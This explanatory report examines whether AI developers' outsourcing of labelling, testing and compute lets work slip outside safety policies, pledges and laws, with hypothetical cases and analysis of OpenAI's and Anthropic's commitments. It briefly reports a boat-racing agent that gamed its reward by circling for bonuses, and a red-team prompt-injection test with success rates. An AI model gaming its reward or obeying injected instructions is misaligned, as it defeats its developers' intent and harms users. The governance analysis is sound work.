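# Outsourcing of staff and computing power in AI development, and whether it escapes governance commitments

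## What do AI companies outsource, and which commitments could that escape?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build their models with a lot of outside help. They buy data from other firms, find people through staffing platforms, rent computers in data centres they don't own, bring in outside testers and sell the finished model through partners. In each case, the AI company is the commissioning company, meaning the company for which an outside organisation does work or supplies computing power. A firm that sells it a service, such as data labelling, staffing or testing, is a vendor.

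The same companies have taken on a growing number of governance commitments, meaning published safety policies, joint pledges and legal duties. Most of these commitments concern what the company itself will do, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities or guarding them against theft. With outsourcing, the person who runs the test or looks after the computer may work for somebody else. Sometimes this makes no difference, because the company that outsourced the work is still responsible for the result. In other cases the commitment stops applying, whether or not anyone planned it.

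### The suppliers behind one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI has published a long safety report on it and a disclosure form about its training data.

The work starts with collecting that data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI gathered some of this with its own web crawler. The rest came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), partner organisations, and private datasets from unnamed third parties. Some of the synthetic data, which AI models generate for other models to learn from, came from third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes much the same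 mix, including private datasets from unnamed suppliers.

Pre-training is next, a long phase in which the model learns patterns from all this material. It takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power that trains or runs AI models. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, and ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Pre-training produces a first version of the model weights, the long list of numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

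Those ten thousand chips often belong to a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computers in its data centres. Anthropic names Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform as the clouds on which it developed Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model than Opus 5. It has since added suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed the $35 billion deal with Lambda, a cloud startup, a week after an even larger hardware contract with Nscale.

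Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant, and it uses most of the outside labour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". These people choose the better of two answers, judge whether an answer is safe, and try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. They are contract workers, which means they work on a company's models but are self-employed, or employed or engaged by a vendor. Anthropic's account of the earlier Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, already listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data.

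Other vendors sell something closer to a finished product. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on American data firms and their Chinese customers, describes the trade in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. A developer that wants its model to make better slides can ask a vendor to build a copy of PowerPoint and a grading scheme, which the vendor may hire management consultants and designers to write. The model makes many slide decks, most of them poor at first, and training reinforces whatever scored well. For programming tasks, vendors buy whole codebases from companies, including records of past bugs and their fixes, and the developer has its model work on the code as it stood before the fix.

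ChinaTalk names Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers. It attributes the improvement between releases of the same model generation, such as from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, entirely to post-training. That may be an overstatement, but if it is roughly right, outside firms supply a good part of the material behind the progress that users notice. OpenAI confirms that it and unnamed vendors created training data for Astra, some of it with experienced professionals who reproduced real office work.

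Before release, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking ability and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work with Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, names two more outside testers, the UK institute and Apollo Research. An outside organisation that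 examines a company's models or safeguards and reports on them acts as an independent assessor.

The last step is release. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can reach the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. So two of the largest cloud providers also sell access to a model that neither of them made.

### The commitments along the way

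A company's frontier safety policy sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish its findings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy.

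Sixteen companies pledged to publish safety policies when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR records four more that joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Because each company must comply with the framework it writes, a company that drafts its framework narrowly also narrows part of what the law can hold it to.

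METR identifies nine elements that recur across the twelve policies, and outsourcing affects some more than others. Eleven policies include protection of model weights. Outsourcing clearly affects this commitment, because the weights have to be on whatever machines train or run the model, including rented ones. Nine policies specify when and how often evaluations take place, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Companies that use outside testers depend on them to meet these commitments. Eight policies include conditions for halting development, but it is unclear how these would apply if a partner is developing the model.

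None of METR's nine elements covers data labelling or the people who do it. A company that outsources ordinary labelling to a vendor may well change which employment rules protect the workers, but it doesn't escape a commitment in its frontier safety policy if the policy never made one about labelling. If the same workers carry out safety evaluations or handle a model before its release, however, the elements on testing and security apply.

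### Why companies outsource anyway

AI companies have strong ordinary reasons to outsource, so evasion is a poor default explanation. The most obvious reason is probably scarce skill. Companies building a model to help lawyers, doctors and bankers need people from those professions to mark its work, and few of them want a full-time job at an AI company. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor connects technology companies with experts who help to train, test and improve AI models, and that its valuation doubled in about a year.

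AI companies also outsource for speed. Sacra's *Surge Embedded in Frontier Labs' Workflows*, a note for investors, claims that even large AI companies with their own pools of annotators go to vendors for niche expertise, outside validation and quick access to groups of people they can't otherwise reach. Sacra has some reason to make demand for a vendor look durable, so the note is weak evidence of how much companies need these firms, but the reasons it gives are believable.

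Then there is the way demand comes and goes. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a report on the contract workers themselves, follows a communications expert on a project for a leading AI company. Soon after she started, the client cut the time allowed for each task and the project's workforce tripled. A company that needs three times as many people this month, and perhaps none of them the next, will tend not to put them on its own payroll. (Whether this is a decent way to treat them is a separate matter.)

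Cost is often another reason to outsource. A vendor that has paid for a codebase or built a copy of an office program can spread the expense by selling similar products to several customers. Renting computers spares a company the years and capital needed to build its own data centres, though it may pay more per hour in the end.

Commitments to independent oversight differ from the others because they call for an outside party. A company that grades its own model has an interest in the grade. METR's *Featured Research* lists some evaluations that METR did in partnership with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others that it did on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain some accountability element, and outside oversight is one form this can take. Doing all the testing in-house would be hard to reconcile with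 a commitment to outside oversight.

### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

With so many innocent reasons in play, the bare fact that a vendor did the work settles very little. It helps to ask three things, in order:

1. Would the commitment have applied if the company had done the work itself?
2. Did it cease to apply, in law or in practice, because someone else did the work?
3. Is there evidence that this was the purpose?

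If the answer to the first question is "no", the gap is in the commitment itself and existed before the company used a vendor. The second question has two parts because a rule's wording may not cover the vendor, or it may cover the vendor but nobody can check compliance. "Routing around" a commitment means having an outside organisation do work so that the commitment no longer binds the company. The phrase is justified only if the answer to all three questions is "yes".

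The third question is the hardest to answer from outside because most of the evidence is private. It would have to be something like an internal message, testimony from a person involved, or a contract with no other sensible explanation. The woman in Bianet's report, for example, asked for a false name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract. A lack of public evidence therefore doesn't clear a company.

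A hypothetical case shows how outsourcing could escape a commitment. A company called Halden has a frontier safety policy that requires every employee to pass a background check before working with any version of a model that lacks safeguards. Five weeks before a release, Halden wants to test whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. It needs twenty virologists to question the version without safeguards, but employs only two. A vendor finds the other eighteen in four days. The vendor has verified only their degrees, and its contract with Halden contains nothing about background checks.

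The check would have applied if Halden had hired the eighteen itself, so the first answer is yes. The second answer is also yes, because the policy covers only employees and these people are not employees. Halden's records contain a request for virologists, a deadline and some negotiation over the price, but no mention of background checks. On that evidence the third answer is no, and it would be wrong to accuse Halden of deliberately avoiding its policy. Even so, an unchecked virologist with bad intentions can do the same harm whether or not Halden meant to avoid the check.

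Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the contract had contained a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to take on its customer's duties, and the vendor had honoured it, the second answer would be no. If the policy had said "anyone" instead of "every employee", but the vendor had refused to disclose its workers' names, the commitment would have formally applied but failed in practice. If a manager at Halden had written, before signing, that using the vendor would avoid six weeks of background checks, the third answer would be yes.

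## How can moving work to another organisation take it outside a commitment?

Halden's policy required background checks to keep dangerous people away from a model without safeguards, but it covered only employees. That wording was good enough until a vendor supplied the virologists, who were not Halden employees and so did not have to pass the checks.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes failures like this in general terms. A rule's purpose is often hard to put into words and harder to check, so its writers use a proxy, something easier to define or measure that usually goes along with the purpose. A rule is misspecified when the proxy no longer serves that purpose. The article takes this idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, assuming it would try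 to win the race. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats.

Outsourcing mostly exposes underinclusive rules, which leave out conduct that their purpose covers. The article draws a parallel with a 1992 US law that put a royalty on equipment for making digital copies of recordings. The law's definition of a recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the law didn't apply because the Rio copied music only from computers. The judges admitted that any manufacturer could avoid the law by passing the music through a computer first. Similarly, an AI developer can take safety work outside a commitment by routing it through a vendor.

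Broadening the wording can make a commitment cover too much. In 2011, as the same article recounts, Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and start again. Similarly, a safety policy for "anyone whose work affects the model" would cover the electricians at a rented data centre. Any usable commitment will probably have some gaps, and outsourcing tends to open five of them.

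### The commitment names only the company

Halden's policy is the simplest case, and a real agreement raises the same question. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The vendors Mercor and Surge AI and the cloud provider Lambda are not on the list.

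According to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, the accord is 308 words long and asks advanced AI labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. A signatory could reasonably decide that its team should also monitor what a vendor's staff do with a model on the vendor's premises, but such a short accord has little room to specify this.

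Economists call an agreement like this an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what happens in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody foresees everything and long contracts are expensive to write. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, drew attention to who decides in the situations a contract leaves open. If the contract is legally enforceable, a court may decide. With a voluntary pledge, the company that made the promise usually interprets it too, and it has an interest in the reading that lets work continue.

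### Neither organisation reaches the threshold

Some duties begin only above a certain size, so two organisations can each stay below the line while their combined work goes over it.

US export controls on computers failed in a similar way. In the 1990s, the government wanted to stop hostile countries from getting machines powerful enough to help design missiles and nuclear weapons, so it restricted exports of any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the limit rose from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by the end of 2000, because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In the late 1990s, engineers also became able to link large numbers of commercial machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A buyer could then import computers that were each below the limit and assemble the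 kind of machine the controls were meant to block, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

Training compute can add up in the same way. Suppose that a law's duties begin above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since repealed. A company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and hands the weights to a partner, which trains the model further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, but each organisation has used only 60% of the threshold. A law that adds up all the compute behind a model would catch this, and a law that looks at each organisation separately would not. (EU law has counting rules of its own, which belong with the other laws below.)

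Splitting the work has drawbacks, though. Clusters made the export controls ineffective only once it was practical to build them, and a company that shares a training run also shares its weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. Having to share them would deter many companies more than the law would.

How an organisation stays under a limit may also be evidence of its purpose. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions there as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too. It's hard to explain the redesign except as a way to meet the limit, whereas a joint training project has plenty of other explanations.

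### Outside resources are missing from the count

A commitment can also set a quantity, such as a number of staff or a share of compute. For example, a company with 500 researchers might promise that one in five of them will work on safety, and assign 100 to do so. If it then brings in 300 contract workers through a vendor to make the model more capable, it still meets its promise, because 20% of its own researchers work on safety. But they now make up only 12.5% of the 800 people doing the work.

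Suppose a fictional company, Halden, pledges 20% of its compute to safety. It has 100 units and uses 20 of them for safety research. It then pays a partner to run another 100 units, all for capability work (work that makes the model better at tasks).

- Counting only Halden's own compute, the safety share is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%.
- Counting all the compute that works for Halden, the share is 20 ÷ 200 = 10%.

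Halden hasn't cut its safety research, so it has kept its word if the pledge was meant to guarantee a certain amount of that research. But the usual reason for stating a percentage is to make safety research keep pace with capabilities, and if that was the purpose, the partner's work has halved the pledge's effect. To get back to 20% of the total without cutting any capability work, Halden would need 45 units of safety research out of 225.

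Selective counting makes the reported share more misleading. Suppose the partner also runs 10 units of safety research, and Halden counts those but not the partner's capability work. Halden can now report that safety research makes up 30 units out of 110, or 27%, when the true share is 30 out of 210, or about 14%.

Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that metrics degrade once developers optimise for them, and that the usual response of replacing each failed metric always lags behind. They mainly discuss tests and audits of AI systems, but a compute share is open to the same pressure. If Halden's managers know that the public watches the share of in-house compute, they have a reason to send the next capability project to a partner. They might equally send it there because the partner has spare chips, and the reported share would look just as good.

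### OpenAI's 20% pledge

For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and announced a team to do the work.

OpenAI's pledge differs from Halden's because its base is the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. Compute that it obtained afterwards, from a partner or anyone else, doesn't count, so a later outsourcing deal can't lower the percentage. But the promised amount also stays the same as the company grows, and OpenAI has grown a great deal.

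"Secured" is also a broad word that, on a natural reading, includes rented computers, which matters for a company like OpenAI. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* describes commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years across a web of partnerships, including $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. These deals came too late to affect the 2023 base, but a new pledge limited to computers that OpenAI owns would leave out a great deal of computing power.

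The timing was vague as well. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year (invented numbers again), it would have 800 in the fourth year. Safety would get 20 of those units, or 2.5%, on the most generous reading, and 5 units, or about 0.6%, on the 5% reading.

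About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began, but they agreed that the team was short of compute. Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

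The Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* asked the company what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post reproduced in NDTV's report of the same title (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

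Altman's version of the pledge covered safety efforts in general, which presumably include work on current products, rather than "superintelligence alignment", and it left out "secured to date". OpenAI does have a partial defence. It said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so denying compute to one team doesn't by itself break the pledge, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But OpenAI introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence, so people understandably took the compute to be for that team. There is good evidence that OpenAI denied the team the compute it needed, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, and outsiders can't check without published figures.

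In Kahn's account, OpenAI executives turned down requests from their own colleagues, and no outsourcing was involved. The case is still relevant because it shows how much a percentage can obscure, even when the total doesn't include a partner's computers.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure is easier to interpret than OpenAI's 20% because its base and dates are given, though one week may not be typical. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because their bases are different.

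Whether a company meets a pledge to devote computing power to safety also depends on what it counts as safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure that matches the one in the 2023 pledge but is otherwise unrelated to it. But if a company ran 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work and counted the monitoring as safety, it would be devoting 20 of its 120 units, or nearly 17%, to safety without doing any safety research.

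### The company no longer sees the work

A commitment can cover outsourced work in full and still fail because the company doesn't know what happened. Suppose Halden promises to publish every serious security incident within 15 days, including incidents at its vendors. One of the contract virologists copies the model's answers to a home laptop, which is later stolen. The vendor finds out, dismisses the virologist and doesn't tell Halden. At the end of the year, Halden reports no incidents and believes its report is true.

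The vendor stays silent because it could lose the contract. Its agreement with Halden may not require it to report problems, or may define "incident" too narrowly to cover a stolen laptop. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analysed a similar problem in private prisons. A contractor who keeps whatever he saves has a strong incentive to cut costs, including in ways that damage quality, if the contract can't specify quality well enough to enforce it. An AI vendor paid per completed task has a similar incentive to keep tasks moving, and a worker who stops to report something odd completes fewer of them. If the vendor hires its own supplier, reports of problems have to pass through one more company with a reason to withhold them.

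Halden also has little incentive to ask vendors hard questions, because asking costs money and may uncover incidents that it then has to publish. In some areas of law, deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as having it, but it is difficult to prove that somebody chose not to look. The stolen laptop is a plausible example, since leaks through vendors have occurred, as the account of contract workers below describes.

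### The party that is liable can't pay

Who did the work also matters when a victim sues over harm. Under the common law of countries such as the US and England, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company that hires an independent contractor, someone who agrees to deliver a result and decides how to achieve it, generally doesn't have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's negligence. The usual justification is that the contractor controls the work and is better placed to prevent accidents.

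The rule has large exceptions. The hiring company is liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a plainly incompetent contractor. It can also be liable if it kept control over how the contractor did the work, or if the work was inherently dangerous, such as demolishing a building on a busy street. Finally, it can be liable if the duty was non-delegable, meaning that a company may pay someone else to carry it out but remains responsible for the result.

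These exceptions could apply to much AI outsourcing. An AI company that dictates the method and the time allowed for each task starts to look as if it has kept control. The client in Bianet's report on contract workers set such a time limit. It is much harder to predict whether a court would regard testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons as inherently dangerous.

If no exception applies, the victim can claim only against the vendor, which may not have enough money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how a party behaves when it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full amount a court might award. Such a party can't lose more than it has, so it tends to take too little care and to engage in risky activities too often. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

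As a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $400 million leak from 5% to 1%. It prevents $16 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay the whole $400 million should buy it. A vendor with total assets of $10 million can lose no more than that, so it skips the precaution, which would reduce its expected loss by only $400,000.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is a real example, though it involved affiliates instead of contractors. A pedestrian hit by a New York cab sued William Carlton, who held shares in ten taxi corporations. Each corporation owned no more than two cabs and carried the minimum $10,000 of liability insurance. New York's highest court held that the complaint, as it stood, gave no ground for making Carlton pay personally. The duty to drive carefully applied to every cab, but the corporation that owned it had little money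 to compensate anyone it injured.

### When outsourcing costs less than compliance

A company that noticed these gaps might calculate whether using one would save money. In a last invented example, Halden can comply with a safety commitment at a cost of $50 million, or outsource the work so that the commitment no longer applies in practice. Outsourcing adds $15 million in contract costs and carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine. It also creates a risk that the vendor leaks the model, which would cost Halden $400 million. The expected cost of outsourcing is the contract cost plus each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

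| | 5% chance of a leak | 10% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Contract costs | $15M | $15M |
| Expected fine | $0.2M | $0.2M |
| Expected loss from a leak | $20M | $40M |
| Total | $35.2M | $55.2M |

Outsourcing is $14.8 million cheaper than compliance if the chance of a leak is 5%, but $5.2 million more expensive if the chance is 10%. The break-even point is 8.7%, and probably no one could estimate the chance of a leak precisely enough to know whether it was above or below that.

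The fine has little effect on Halden's choice. Even if the fine were certain, outsourcing at the lower leak risk would cost only $36 million. With a 20% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $75 million for compliance to be cheaper.

The answer changes again if Halden doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose $300 million of the damage from a leak falls on the public, and neither Halden nor its vendor pays for it. Halden's expected cost is then $20.2 million at the lower risk and $25.2 million at the higher one, so outsourcing saves it money in both cases. At the higher risk, outsourcing is still a bad deal for society as a whole, because the full expected cost remains $55.2 million.

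The model also assumes that compliance eliminates the risk of a leak, which is optimistic about Halden's own staff. If in-house work carried a 2% chance of the same leak, compliance would cost $58 million, and outsourcing would be slightly cheaper even at a 10% leak risk. The model leaves out delay too, although a few weeks' head start on a competitor may be worth more to a company than any sum in the table.

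Concern for its reputation would give Halden a reason to comply, because customers and regulators may react badly to the evasion itself, whether or not anything leaks. A 15% chance of an exposure that costs Halden $100 million would add $15 million to the expected cost of evasion, just enough to make compliance cheaper at the lower leak risk.

Staff may also refuse to cooperate, resign or go public. Leike said when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2026, AP reported that three researchers had said OpenAI fired them and had posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". A plan to avoid a safety commitment through a vendor would need the cooperation of colleagues like these, though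 none of them was complaining about outsourcing. How much their objections affect a company depends partly on whether they are free to speak. In 2024, according to Kahn, OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

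## Do companies' safety policies cover contractors, vendors and cloud providers?

Real safety policies, like the invented one at Halden, contain promises about a company's own people and procedures that may not cover a vendor's workers. Other promises are about the model itself, such as a promise to safeguard any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. These promises still apply when a vendor tests the model in the vendor's own office.

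Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, never mentions vendors or cloud providers. It mentions contractors once, in a set of recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow. Some outsourced work is still covered, because several of the firmer promises are about models.

### Promises about models

METR's comparison of safety policies quotes key passages from the other large developers' policies as of December 2025. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's current promise to report on risk.

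| Company | Central passage | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No deployment of a model with "High" capability until the risk is low enough; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | "Models" and "covered systems" |
| Google DeepMind | Defines capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation | "Frontier AI models or systems" |
| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk | "A frontier AI" |
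| Microsoft | Rate dangerous capabilities from low to critical, to inform decisions on safeguards and deployment | "A model" |
| Amazon | The development team applies safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | "An Amazon frontier model" |
| xAI | Sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | "Its AI models" |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | "Anthropic's models and actions" |

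None of these passages depends on who employs the people doing the work. If OpenAI hired a vendor to do the last stage of training on a model with "Critical" abilities, the model would still be under development and still need safeguards. xAI's wording is much weaker than the rest because "may utilize" commits the company to very little, whether the work is done in-house or outside.

It can be harder to tell whose model it is when one company sells access to another's. Amazon sells access to GPT-6 Astra through its Bedrock service, but nobody would normally call Astra an Amazon frontier model, so only OpenAI's promise applies to it. This is sensible because OpenAI built the model and knows it best, but it also means that a company can sell a frontier model from its own data centres without making any promise about that model in this passage.

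A similar problem arises when a partner trains a model further. Suppose Halden hands its weights to a partner, which trains the model for another two months and renames it. Halden could say the new model belongs to the partner, in which case a promise by Halden to stop development would not cover it. Even if Halden accepted that the model was still its own, it could stop the partner's work only if their contract gave it the right to.

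Anthropic's Risk Reports have a narrower gap, which concerns unreleased models that a partner runs for its own purposes, on its own premises. The reports cover every model Anthropic has publicly deployed, plus any "internally deployed" model it judges significantly riskier, in certain respects, than the models in earlier reports. A model run this way is not publicly deployed, and most people wouldn't call it internally deployed either. Anthropic could choose to treat it as internal, but the wording doesn't clearly require the reports to cover it before it goes on general sale.

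### The people who handle the models

For each dangerous capability it lists, Anthropic's policy sets out what Anthropic itself plans to do and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it separates the two because it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. If one developer paused while competitors carried on with weaker protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace.

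The policy mentions contractors only in the industry column, where it recommends that a developer restrict the ability of "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive, to get around its internal rules on using models. The recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic defines as roughly doubling the rate of progress.

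Anthropic now says it has met that threshold, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. As Zinner points out, the filing is consistent with a report dated the day before, which states that Anthropic doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

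The filing makes the recommendation about contractors relevant, but doesn't make it a promise. It could come close to one only if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay its work as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" the recommendations. Those conditions will rarely both hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports his view that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

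Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders". A contract worker with an Anthropic login plausibly counts as an insider. But the plan covers "our internal AI development", and work that a contractor does on a vendor's computers may not appear in Anthropic's logs.

#### How many insiders are there?

Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which are safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it narrowed the security part of these protections to leave out "sophisticated insiders" as well as insiders working under the control of a state. According to the policy's changelog, the main danger was large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick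 that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the model didn't change the risk much.

In the changelog, that argument covers only employees, but some of a vendor's engineers and some of the cloud provider's technicians might also be able to steal a model. The argument may well hold for this larger group too, since a few hundred possible thieves are still far fewer than millions of users.

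The policy covers Halden's virologists better. Anthropic's protections include access controls for trusted users exempt from classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Outside virologists who question a model without those filters would be exempt users, so the controls should apply to them whoever employs them. On the first two of the three questions, then, the commitment would have applied in-house and, at least on paper, did not stop applying because an outsider did the work.

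The policy does not specify what those controls involve, but Anthropic's page about the policy's history still includes plans from October 2024 that give some idea (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic intended to vet any partner that needed looser safeguards, looking at how trustworthy it was and whether its purpose was beneficial. It also intended to make access to model weights temporary and to require several people to authorise it.

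The same plans include internal cloud security standards and regular audits to catch "cloud misconfiguration". These measures address mistakes by the customer, such as leaving a storage folder open to the internet, but not a dishonest technician at the cloud provider. Encryption and other controls might protect against that, and Anthropic may well use them. Anthropic describes all these plans as non-binding.

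Newer details belong in the Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on model weight security and on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed-off computer environment during training and tests). Under the policy, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or track and report noteworthy departures. A statement about rented computers in a Risk Report would therefore bind Anthropic to some extent, though the company could depart from it and disclose the change afterwards.

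### Who reviews the contracts and hears the complaints

The clause that deals most directly with outside arrangements requires Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. But the size of a contract is a poor guide to how much harm the people working under it could do. Anthropic's cloud deal with Lambda is surely major, while a contract for eighteen virologists is probably not, even though they might see a model at its most dangerous.

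The review is also limited by what the policy covers. An officer checking a labelling contract for consistency with a policy that never mentions vendors has little to check. The officer could still ask whether the vendor protects the model as well as Anthropic would, and a careful one presumably does, but the policy doesn't explicitly include that question.

Contract workers have fewer ways to report problems. Anthropic promises "Anthropic staff" a process for reporting possible violations, anonymously if they wish, and protection from retaliation. "Staff" might include a self-employed person working on Anthropic's systems, but it is much less likely to include someone on a vendor's payroll.

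Non-disparagement clauses forbid people to criticise a company. The promise not to use them in a way that could discourage safety concerns protects only employees, former employees and candidates. It does not address a vendor's own confidentiality terms, like those described in Bianet's report.

Knowledge of the safety plans is unevenly spread too. All of Anthropic's full-time employees receive its safety roadmap, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. These employees serve partly as a check, because they can object if they think the public version leaves out something important. A contract worker who sees the public version, like any other reader, has no way to make that comparison. (There are good security reasons not to send such documents to thousands of people at other companies.)

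### Who can make an exception?

Even a policy that clearly covers outside work can have little effect if the company may excuse itself. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The chief executive and the officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

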